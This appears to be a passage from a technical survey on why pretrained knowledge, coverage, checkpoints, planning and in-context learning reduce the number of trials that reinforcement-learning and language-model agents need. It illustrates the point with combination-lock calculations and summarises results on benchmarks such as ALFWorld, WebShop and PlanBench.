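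Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a *coverage profile* that describes when this works. Let π be a source of good responses and π̂ (pi-hat) the model. Draw a prompt x, then a response y from π. The coverage profile at N is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

It is the share of good responses that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. If each prompt has exactly one right response, it is the share of prompts for which the model gives that response a probability of 1/N or less.

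For example, imagine a model that opens half the locks in a collection with probability 1/2 per attempt, and the other half with probability 10^-12. Its coverage profile is 0.5 for every N from three to a trillion. Ten attempts per lock will open nearly all of the first group, but even a billion will open hardly any of the second. You can't tell this from the average success rate, which is 25%.

Coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. If the right response has a probability of at least 1/N, N attempts all miss it at most about 37% of the time, and a few times as many attempts almost never all miss it. If its probability is far below 1/N, N attempts will most likely all fail. Up to constant factors, best-of-N therefore fails in exactly the cases that the coverage profile counts.

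A harder question is whether predicting text produces good coverage. Pretraining minimises *cross-entropy*, the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual text. Subtracting the unpredictability of the text itself leaves the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio in the definition above. The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so it generally grows with response length. Chen and colleagues show that it can still be at least H/(4n) after n examples, even for a family of models with a single adjustable number.

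If we derive coverage from the KL divergence, we need about e^(KL/ε) attempts to bring the failure rate down to ε. With a divergence of 0.01 per token and a target failure rate of 10%, that is about 500 million attempts for a response of 200 tokens, and e^200 for 2,000 tokens. If that many attempts were needed, the hardness argument would apply to pretrained models almost unchanged.

But the average can be terrible even when coverage is good. Suppose a response occurs one time in a thousand, and the model has learned from 500 examples. More likely than not, none of the examples contains that response, and the model that best fits the data gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model fails to cover only one response in a thousand.

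Chen and colleagues prove that this generalises. If a model gives an example less than 1/N of its probability under the true source, the model scores at least log N lower than the true source on that example, by the measure that training maximises. A model that does this on many examples scores worse overall than the true source, so training would not have selected it. The argument limits how often the model can be badly wrong, regardless of how wrong it is in those cases, so it avoids the terms that make the KL divergence grow. For a simple family of text models with d parameters, the coverage profile shrinks roughly as d/n and depends only logarithmically on response length.

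In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not depend on length. In some training runs, the KL divergence kept improving as coverage got worse.

The theorem describes the model that fits the data best, and training by gradient steps may not find it. Chen and colleagues construct cases where the standard method, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over the data, gives coverage that does get worse with length. Rescaling each step to a similar size removes the dependence on length in their setting. They suspect but have not proved that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, benefits for the same reason.

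For models with very many parameters, they replace the length of a response with its *inherent variance*, which roughly counts the tokens that are hard to predict from what precedes them. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, so this measure formalizes the example of the lock with 180 digits printed on the door.

However, all these guarantees compare the model with its training data, which may not contain good solutions to the task. Chen and colleagues assume that it does. If a random draw from the data source solves the task 10% of the time, a model that covers the source well will solve it within a moderate number of attempts. But task length can still affect how often the data contain a correct solution, even though it no longer affects how hard it is to learn from the data. If people almost never complete a certain kind of 2,000-step project without a mistake, a model can cover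 their writing perfectly and still almost never produce a flawless project.

### Reinforcement learning from a base model

RL can in principle go further than sampling because it uses each reward to change what the model tries next. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines how much the base model still matters with the best possible RL algorithm.

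In their setting, an algorithm receives prompts, draws responses from the base model and can query the reward of any response it has drawn. The objective is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so a small β allows large changes. They count reward queries (T_data) separately from responses drawn (T_comp). T_data matters when a reward requires a human judge or a slow experiment, while T_comp is a proxy for computing time.

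The *coverage coefficient* C_cov is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response above its probability in the base model. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw before a good one turns up by chance. Let R_max be the largest possible reward. Unless an algorithm asks for the rewards of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, there are problems on which it needs

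T_comp ≳ min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}.

The result also requires enough features, a condition explained below. The second term in the bracket is a ceiling on how much the best policy can raise a response's probability. When drifting is penalized with weight β, the increase is at most a factor of exp(R_max/β), which is about 485 million for a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.05.

In the proof, the only good response is hidden and has a low probability under the base model. The algorithm may also draw from adjusted versions of the base model, but an adjustment helps only if it already points almost exactly towards the hidden response. The algorithm can either search for such an adjustment, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or keep drawing from the base model until the response appears. This is much like the closed lock, with C_cov in place of the 10^20 sequences.

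The number of rewards needed, unlike the number of samples, does not have to depend on coverage. Online DPO, a simple method that queries the reward for whatever its current policy produces, can need as many rewards as the bound above requires samples. SpannerSampling, an algorithm designed by Foster and colleagues, removes this dependence on coverage entirely.

SpannerSampling describes each response by d features and assumes that differences in reward are weighted sums of differences in these features. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that its earlier data do not cover. The d features allow a limited number of new directions, so these requests eventually stop, but the algorithm can keep drawing pairs for as long as necessary. It then repeatedly fits a reward model, draws responses that this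 model rates highly, and requests their rewards to correct the fit. It draws these responses by filtering responses from the base model, ignoring predictions about poorly covered directions. The number of responses it draws is proportional to C_cov times polynomial factors.

The filtering is essential. Foster and colleagues prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that an algorithm which explores only by sampling from adjusted versions of the base model can't be efficient in both its use of rewards and its computing time. This rules out many proposals that change only the training objective.

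So the sample count in the hardness argument combines two quantities, the rewards an agent needs and the computation it needs. With good features, an agent could learn from few rewards even if its base model rarely succeeds, though it would need more computation. That is a very good trade if a reward takes a month to arrive and a draft takes a minute to write, but it isn't available without good features. In the closed lock, the failure of one code gives no information about the others, so d would have to be about as large as the number of codes. The theorems also cover only a simplified kind of training, in which the features stay fixed and only their weights change.

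The paper's final result bears most directly on length. C_cov compares whole responses, so in the lock with a 0.9 prior it can be in the hundreds of millions at 200 digits, although the factor at any single step is only 1/0.9, or 1.11. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computing time is polynomial in the largest single-step factor and the number of rewards, which is also polynomial in H. In their example, the single-step factor is 2 and the factor for the complete response is 2^H. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, learning which partial responses lead to high reward.

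When the lock shows its state, the agent needs far fewer attempts because it can record each correct digit as it finds it. With 200 digits and a prior that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the agent fails about 22 times on average before it opens the lock. The closed lock, which hides its state, takes an average of 1.4 billion attempts.

Two assumptions make this possible for text. First, the algorithm must be able to return to an earlier point and continue differently. This is trivial for a proof or a program, but an agent can't unsend an email. Second, the features must be good enough to describe the best policy step by step, which comes close to assuming that partial progress is recognisable. The closed lock can't satisfy this second assumption with a modest number of features, because the theorem would then imply that the lock can be opened in far fewer attempts than the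 counting argument allows. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, and its polynomials are large.

### Guides and beliefs

Prior skill can also help by taking an agent to states it can learn from. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) let an existing *guide policy* play the first part of each episode and a learning policy play the rest. At first the learner practises only the last few steps, where reward is near. As the learner improves, the guide hands over earlier and earlier, until the learner plays the entire episode.

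"Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning" proves that on a combination lock, where simple random exploration takes exponentially many episodes, the jump-start method needs only a polynomial number. The guide policy doesn't have to finish the task, but it does have to visit the situations that the best policy visits, and the bound includes a factor for how much less often it visits them than the best policy does. That factor can itself grow exponentially with the length of the lock. For example, a guide that enters each digit correctly with probability 0.9 reaches the last digit of a 20-digit lock about once in seven episodes, and the last digit of a 200-digit lock about once in 1.3 billion.

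Russo and Van Roy (2016), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, treat prior knowledge as a set of beliefs about which action is best. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one possible world from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates its beliefs on the result. If it chooses among K actions T times, with rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most

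√(K × E × T / 2),

where E is the *entropy* of its initial beliefs about the best action. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in natural units of about 1.44 bits. It is zero for an agent that already knows the answer.

With ten actions that seem equally likely to be best, the entropy is 2.3, and the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per choice after about 1,150 choices. If the agent starts 90% confident in one action, and such confidence is right 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.54 and about 270 choices are enough, roughly a quarter as many. The bound still depends on the full number of actions, K, because the formula assumes that trying one action reveals nothing about the others.

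For the closed lock, K is the number of codes. A prior that puts 90% probability on one value for each of the twenty digits lowers the uncertainty from 66 bits to about 16, but K is still 10^20, so the bound is useless.

With a prior described this way, we can also see an assumption in the first lock calculation. The agent gave the true digit a probability of 0.9 at every position, so its mistakes were random and the next attempt would probably not repeat them. If instead the agent's best guess is right for 90% of the digits, about twenty of its guesses for a 200-digit code are wrong and will still be wrong on the next attempt. The best it can do is try all codes in order of plausibility, which takes about 10^46 attempts for an even chance of opening the lock.

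The two agents have the same accuracy per step, but one needs 1.4 billion attempts and the other 10^46. We therefore can't predict how much retrying will help from a measured single-step accuracy of 90%. We also need to know whether the model fails occasionally on every problem or consistently on some, which the coverage profile records.

### Behaviour without precedent

Everything so far depends on the right behaviour having a reasonable probability before RL begins. The coverage theorem guarantees only that a model covers what its data cover, so it gives no guarantee for behaviour that is missing from human data.

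*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) points out that common RL methods then stop learning completely. GRPO, for example, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all score zero, none is above average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This is the same zero-gradient problem as in Kakade's row of states.

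They remedy this by adding a bonus for novelty. They represent each response by the average of the model's internal activations over that response, and reward responses whose representations differ from those of the others in the group. Pretraining thus helps in a second way, by providing representations that distinguish responses that really differ from those that only use different words. On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained one did with 256. This roughly threefold reduction is useful, but small compared with the exponentials in the lower bounds.

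*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) also considers deliberate exploration, in a theoretical study of models that train on their own responses without outside reward. A response's score is its probability under the base model. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples works if the base model covers such responses well enough, while RL with deliberate exploration can succeed without that coverage. However, the analysis assumes that the best-fitting model can always be found exactly. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues suggests that this step may require too much computation when coverage is poor.

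The number of attempts an agent needs depends on how many of the required moves are new and on where the rewards come. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and a pretrained model already gets 197 of them right. The other three are moves that nobody has written about, and the model makes each with a probability of one in a thousand. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent needs about a billion attempts. If each of the three moves brings its own reward and the agent can continue from there, it needs about three thousand. With thirty such moves and a single reward at the end, it needs 10^90, because the prior helps only with the steps that people already knew how to do.

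## Planning and scaffolding at run time, in theory and in tests

A pretrained model may be able to predict what each action does even if nobody has written down the sequence that solves the task. An agent can use these predictions to work out the sequence before it acts, so that most of its failed attempts happen during planning rather than in the environment.

### Computation instead of trials

Suppose the agent in the key-and-chest game knows where everything is, that the key opens the chest, and that the sword kills the monster. It then needs no trials, because it can simulate sequences of actions, in its own text or in a program, until it finds one that kills the monster, and then carry that one out. All it still needs is enough computation for the search.

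The computation needed to plan at run time can be as large as the number of trials it replaces. For example, the sparse-sampling algorithm of Kearns, Mansour and Ng builds a tree of simulated futures whose size does not depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon.

Planning also remains difficult when the rules are fully written out. A short list of objects and of what each action requires and changes can describe a planning problem with an enormous number of states. Complexity theorists proved in the 1990s that deciding whether such a problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in the better-known class NP. Nearly all experts believe that no efficient general algorithm exists.

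A task with simple rules can still be hard because it requires a long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of D disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is more than a million for 20 disks.

An agent that plans may still face exponential growth, but in computation, where a failed attempt uses few resources and does no damage. It can also use what it knows to shorten the search. Suppose a game takes twenty steps, with ten possible actions at each, and the agent knows three intermediate goals that divide the game into four stretches of five steps. It then has to search at most 4 × 10^5 sequences instead of 10^20. A general planning program has to discover such goals, but a language model may be able to draw them from its training text, which includes many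 stories in which someone has to find a key before a sword.

Planning also requires accurate knowledge of how the environment responds, and pretraining supplies only part of it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests how much the missing part matters in ALFWorld, a text environment where an agent finds and handles household objects. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that completed 13% of the tasks. They let it act, then trained it to predict the environment's reply to each action, rewarding predictions that were close in meaning to the real reply. They never told the model whether it had completed a task, but its success rate rose to 32.6%.

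Ordinary RL on task success reached 81.0%, and it reached 87.9% when the prediction training came first. Learning how the environment works therefore replaced only part of what the model could learn from reward. The type of prediction training also mattered, since training the same model to reproduce the replies word for word lowered its success rate to 2.8%.

### What an agent does with a task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why an invoicing program charges some customers twice. The scaffold gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as a file editor and a command line. The model drafts a plan to reproduce the error, find the code responsible, change it, and run the tests. Each step is a subgoal whose completion the agent can check fairly easily.

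The model then writes a single action, such as a command to search the code for the word "charge". The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model continues from. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and acting *ReAct*. If the output shows that two different functions can charge a customer, the model revises the plan to examine both. Control engineers use the same approach in receding-horizon planning, where a controller plans many steps ahead, carries out one, and plans again with the new information.

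After a few hundred actions, the record may be too long for the model to use well. The agent therefore keeps a file of notes, such as which functions it has ruled out and which test triggers the error. The scaffold can then restart the model with only the request and the notes.

When the model marks a subgoal as complete, the scaffold runs a check, here the program's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold can restore the earlier version of the code and let the model try again. The model now has the error message in its context, so it doesn't have to repeat the same attempt.

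The model's weights stay fixed. The error message also helps with credit assignment, since it may show which line failed. An RL algorithm that receives one number after forty actions has to compare many attempts to get the same information.

### Checkpoints and retries

We can use the lock to estimate the value of checks and retries. An agent that enters each of 200 digits correctly with probability 0.9 needs about 1.4 billion attempts on average if the lock responds only at the end. Now suppose the lock clicks after every 20 correct digits, and the agent can re-enter a segment that didn't produce a click. A segment succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it takes 8.2 attempts on average. The ten segments take about 82 segment attempts in total, or roughly 1,640 digits.

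A lock with 400 digits takes twice as many segment attempts, about 164. Without the clicks, doubling the length would square the number of attempts, to about 2 × 10^18. In general, H steps in segments of length L take (H/L) × (1/0.9)^L attempts, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the distance between checks but only linearly with the length of the task.

This requires a reliable check. If the lock also clicks for one wrong segment in a hundred, a segment that produces a click is correct 93% of the time, and all ten are correct about half the time. If it clicks for one wrong segment in ten, the agent gets all ten right about once in 230 attempts at the full code. Longer tasks need a more reliable check. With 100 segments, even a check that passes one wrong segment in a hundred gives a correct code less than once in a thousand attempts.

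Steps must also be reversible. The agent fails about 72 times on the way to its ten successes. If one failure in a hundred does irreversible damage, such as triggering a lockout, the agent again has only about an even chance of finishing. This risk matters little when the agent edits a copy of the invoicing program, but a great deal when it sends corrected bills to customers.

Retries also can't get the agent past a digit it consistently gets wrong, unless the check returns information that changes its guess.

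### Long chains of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated execution from planning by giving models the plan, along with a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total, so it didn't have to plan or recall anything from pretraining.

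If a model gets each step right with constant probability p and never corrects itself, it completes a task of length

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

with probability s. At s = 0.5, this is about 7 steps for p = 0.9, 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy can therefore multiply the length of task a model completes by ten.

In practice the accuracy was not constant. Qwen3-32B, answering without writing out any reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its running totals were still error-free after 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with more errors. They tested this by inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models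 with more than 200 billion parameters.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that RL had trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed to add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures don't transfer to tasks in which each step depends on the one before, because in addition a model can sum parts of the list separately.

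The Tower of Hanoi has that dependence. In a well-known 2025 test, leading models reliably solved it with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve it with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Because it never sees the rest of the record, earlier text cannot confuse it. The system asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

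1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.9, raising the required lead by one vote cuts the chance of a wrong decision about ninefold. A lead of four votes gives a 97% chance of getting all 200 steps right, and a lead of eight gives about the same chance for a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so the total number of calls grows a little faster than the length.

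Voting needs no outside check, because agreement between answers provides one as long as no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. On the Hanoi puzzle, gpt-4.1-mini met this condition. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong in both runs. MAKER also discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted, since such responses tended to come from confused reasoning that made the same errors likely to recur. In the full run, a lead of three votes was enough, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

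The result is evidence only about execution. People supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so MAKER didn't have to find a plan. The earlier failure at Hanoi doesn't show that the models couldn't plan, either. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) point out in *LEAD* that the same models could write a Python program that prints the whole solution.

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same voting method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves to make two rows of n pieces change places. They again supplied the strategy. GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side and never with 15, but solved it 96% of the time with 16, which takes 33 more moves than 15.

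The cause was a few hard moves. On most moves the model made almost no errors, but on these it was wrong more than half the time and usually gave the same wrong answer, so adding votes made that answer more likely to win. The agent that repeats its mistakes in the lock example has the same problem. A single move of this kind stops the whole task, however well the model does on the others.

They fixed this by giving up some of the isolation. Where the votes disagreed, the system had the model generate the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model could detect and correct. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle in all runs, and the older o4-mini went from 0% to 76% with 13 pieces. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so an agent could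 probably get past some of them by switching models.

### Tests of planning

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also study looking ahead, and argue that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. In their experiments, an agent built on LLaMA 3.1 8B answered questions by moving through a network of facts, for instance from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a part of the network guaranteed to contain a route to the answer, so the agent had all the information it needed.

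The researchers compared three ways of choosing a move. The greedy agent took the move that looked best immediately, beam search kept several of the best-looking partial routes, and the lookahead agent simulated what would follow each move and chose by the outcome. As the required number of moves increased, the greedy agent's accuracy fell quickly and beam search helped only a little, while the lookahead agent's accuracy fell more slowly. The first move explained much of the difference. All three agents did equally well when forced to begin with a correct move, and all failed when forced to begin with an attractive dead end.

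The paper also proves that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any score that ranks action a above action b in some situation, there is an environment in which a leads to no reward and b leads to an arbitrarily large one. Beam search fails in a similar way if there are enough high-scoring dead ends to fill the beam. In some of these environments, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

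The theorem holds because the score need not contain any information about the future. If the score were the best reward still achievable after each action, the greedy agent would act perfectly. A pretrained model's preference for picking up a key contains some of this information, since it comes partly from stories in which the key proved useful. A model can also look ahead by describing the consequences of several moves in its chain of thought before it picks one. So the theorem shows a weakness of one way of choosing actions, and whether a particular model chooses this way is an empirical question. The experiments used a small model from 2024, so they can't answer that question for current models.

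The evidence on larger models has changed quickly. As recently as 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues published a paper titled *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Much of the debate concerned PlanBench, a set of problems in which the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as moving parcels between cities by truck and plane. Some problems replace the familiar words with misleading or meaningless ones, so that a model can't rely on having read similar solutions.

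*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) gives results on four PlanBench datasets, two of them disguised in this way. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the problems on its own. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own. With a scaffold built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems, it solved every problem in three datasets and over 90% in the fourth. The scaffold made no difference to Gemini-3-flash's results but raised the smaller GPT-5-mini's from 77% to 92%. Models of similar age can thus differ in how well they plan, and a scaffold can often make up for a weaker model's shortfall.

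*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared language models with specialised planning programs on eight kinds of problem from a 2023 international planning competition, in ordinary and disguised wording. The researchers generated new problems, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training, and checked every plan with a validation program. The strongest models produced valid plans of several hundred steps and surpassed the specialised programs on some challenging benchmarks. The general claim that language models can't plan was therefore out of date by 2025, at least for problems with complete written rules.

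Spatial problems remain harder. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about topological relations such as how things are connected, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.5% on reasoning tasks and 49.8% on planning tasks. All the models averaged lower on planning than on reasoning, but the two groups contain different tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from planning itself. On the easy level, where human scores are available, both Astra and people did better on planning than on reasoning. Astra scored 81.9% on planning and 76.3% on reasoning, while people scored 99.9% and 94.2%.

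Practical tasks usually don't come with the rules that these benchmarks provide. On a website, an agent finds out what a button does by pressing it. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) examined agents on WebArena-Lite, a collection of tasks on realistic websites. An agent using Gemini-2.5-Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs, often because it repeated actions that achieved nothing. The model dates from 2025, and current ones may well get stuck less often.

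The researchers then had the agent divide each task into explicit subgoals and track which ones it had reached. This raised the success rate of Gemini models by about ten percentage points without any training, a useful gain but much smaller than the one in the lock calculation. On a website, the agent often can't be sure it has reached a subgoal, and a retry tends to repeat the original mistake.

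Subgoals had a larger effect in training. Gemma3-12B, an open model, completed 6.4% of the tasks at first and 43.0% after RL training that also rewarded intermediate milestones. The best earlier open system, also trained with RL, reached 38.4%, so the milestones account for only part of the increase. A second model judged whether the agent had reached each milestone, so the judge's errors could affect the training.

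Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Internalizing the Future* that training a model on examples in which an agent predicts what will happen before it acts can teach the model to write forecasts without making them accurate. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on search tasks, in which it answered questions by looking up passages. In some of the training examples, the agent wrote a short forecast of the coming steps and estimated the chance of success before each action. The resulting forecasts were often wrong or poorly connected to what happened. The model's average score was 37.4%, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on the same kind of examples without forecasts.

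The result changed when a much larger training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning had already included forecasts. The model with forecasts then scored 41.8%, compared with 39.9% for the one without them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can bring out an ability to predict but can't create it.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Forecasts lowered the score by only 0.8 points, on one small model, and raised it by 0.7 points on mathematics problems. After RL on task success, the model that had learned forecasts only in fine-tuning scored slightly higher on the search tasks, at 47.0% to 46.1%. The best result, 50.6%, came from the larger training stage followed by RL that also rewarded accurate forecasts. That RL stage gave credit when the predicted milestones later occurred, and penalised the squared difference between the stated chance of success and the outcome (1 for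 success, 0 for failure). The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a written plan as evidence that the agent can foresee the effects of its actions.

### Learning during an attempt

An agent that doesn't know the rules can learn them without changing its weights. Its observations become part of the text it reads before each action, and the model can use them like any other information. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

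The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows how such learning can follow from ordinary prediction. It trains on many different tasks. For each task, it receives the current situation and a record of some actions and their results, and must predict the best action. To minimise its log loss, it must give each action the exact probability that the action is best, given the record.

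Suppose the training games put the key in the kitchen 60% of the time, in the bedroom 30% and in the hall 10%. In a new game, the network should give the three rooms these probabilities. After searching the kitchen without finding the key, it should give 75% to the bedroom and 25% to the hall. It would make this update without a programmed rule for updating beliefs and without any change to its weights during the game. An agent that picks its actions at random according to these probabilities is doing Thompson sampling (or posterior sampling), the method for which Russo and Van Roy proved their bound.

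A real network approximates the ideal predictions, and its predictions can be badly wrong in games unlike those it trained on. The method also needs someone to label every training task with the best action. Language models get no such labels, but their training text includes accounts of people who tried something, saw what happened and drew a conclusion.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn to experiment from such accounts alone. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others. The connections changed between episodes. An expert program first altered each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned to imitate recordings of the expert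 and never acted during training.

In all the recordings, D had no influence on E. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E, and told it to maximise E. It experimented, discovered the connection and achieved nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network also learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

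Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, showed a weaker version of the same ability. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object brought a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, it could identify the third when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

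These results weaken the argument that a system trained on passive data can learn only correlations. The recordings contained experiments, so the network could learn how to experiment without having carried out any itself. But the worlds were tiny and offered few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems will develop more robust strategies if they also train by acting.

Imitation can also produce the wrong behavior when the expert knows something the imitator doesn't. For example, the players in a set of recordings might have been told where a key was and gone straight to it. A network that imitates them may pick a room at random and then treat its own choice as evidence that the key is there, because the recorded players always chose the right room. These recordings also don't show how to search, as recordings of players who had to find the key themselves would.

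Current agents don't always explore enough on their own. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent first explore and write a summary of where things were and what it could do with them, then use the summary to complete the task. They compared this with starting the task immediately, with the same total number of steps. In ALFWorld, exploring first raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 21.9% to 46.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, already succeeded 96.6% of the time and rose to 99.6%. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments in text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 32.3% to 41.2%.

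Agents that wrote their summary while working on the task usually gained less, so the order seems to matter. However, the agents that explored first had also practised on separate training tasks and recorded general rules, such as which commands the environment accepts. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of exploring first and having these notes.

Liu and colleagues also tested their explore-first method on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Leading models scored close to zero at the time, and the method improved on this in 22 of 25 games.

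## Agents with and without pretrained knowledge in the same environments

Researchers can measure how much prior knowledge helps by putting agents with and without it in the same environment and counting the trials each needs. Researchers can come closer to a controlled experiment with people, because they can redraw a game so that a player's knowledge no longer applies.

### Players who cannot recognise a key

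In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared people with an RL agent on a small platform game that had ladders, spikes and a key. People who had never seen the game and got no instructions finished it in about two minutes and 3,000 key presses. An RL agent with a curiosity bonus needed about four million actions, or 37 hours of continuous play. The researchers then disguised the game, for instance by replacing the pictures of objects with plain coloured blocks. When they removed all the familiar cues at once, people needed more than twenty minutes.

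Recognisable objects therefore made people about ten times faster. The RL agent took roughly a hundred times as long on the original game as people did on the fully disguised one. Prior knowledge probably explains part of this remaining gap too, since people still expect a game to have a goal and whatever killed them once to kill them again. A better way of learning may explain another part, but the experiment can't separate the two.

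*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) compared people and programs on ten games drawn as grids of coloured squares, where players had to discover both the rules and the goal. Within ten lives, the median person solved nine of the ten games. A deep RL agent that started from scratch completed no levels. An agent built on LLaMA-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, reasoned before acting and kept notes, but it completed the first level in only three games and no later levels in any.

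A fourth player, a program, solved all ten games. It kept twenty candidate sets of rules, simulated what each one predicted, and revised them after every few moves. Even with only five kinds of object, there are more possible rule sets than the 10^20 codes for the twenty-digit lock. But a collision between two objects tests one rule on its own, so the program could work out the rules separately, as an agent can work out the digits of a lock that shows its progress. It also had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the formal language in which they had written the games, so it started with the forms a rule could take.

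Advice from an earlier player cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. It helped most in games with hidden mechanics or many hazards, and least in games that depended on quick reactions. Wrong advice did harm, as when one player avoided harmless green blocks for the first three lives after reading that they were dangerous. The LLaMA agent received the same kind of advice but still solved the first level of only three games. It could read the sentences, so it must have had trouble turning them into moves.

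### Household tasks and shopping

ALFWorld, the text environment with household objects, suits pretrained models much better. An agent receives a goal, such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, in a house that may have more than 50 places to look. An agent pretrained on text about houses will start with the desks, while one starting from scratch has to search every place.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced a method, also called ReAct, in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and action. They gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, two worked examples for each type of task and tested it on 134 unfamiliar games without changing its weights. PaLM completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts, 48% with the worst and an average of 57% across all six. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert recordings for each type of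 task, completed 37%.

BUTLER learned by imitation, so this comparison doesn't measure how well an agent trained with RL from scratch would do. BUTLER also wasn't the strongest trained agent. Other researchers had fine-tuned the much smaller GPT-2 on 3,553 tasks and done far better than BUTLER, but Yao and colleagues left out that result because the model had trained on all the task types together.

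The same experiments show what thinking adds, which comparing CALM with later agents could not. When the researchers removed the thoughts from the worked examples, PaLM wrote only actions, and its best result fell from 71% to 45%. It failed to break goals into parts or lost track of where things were. In another version, the thoughts could only restate what the agent saw and what it still had to do. That version reached 53%, so most of the benefit came from planning and common sense about where to look, rather than from extra text alone.

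WebShop simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets an instruction, such as to find a nickel-finished nightstand with drawers for less than $140, and succeeds if its purchase meets every requirement. PaLM with ReAct, given one worked example, succeeded 40.0% of the time. An agent trained on 1,012 recordings of people shopping succeeded 29.1% of the time, and 28.7% after further RL on more than 10,000 instructions. Expert human shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time.

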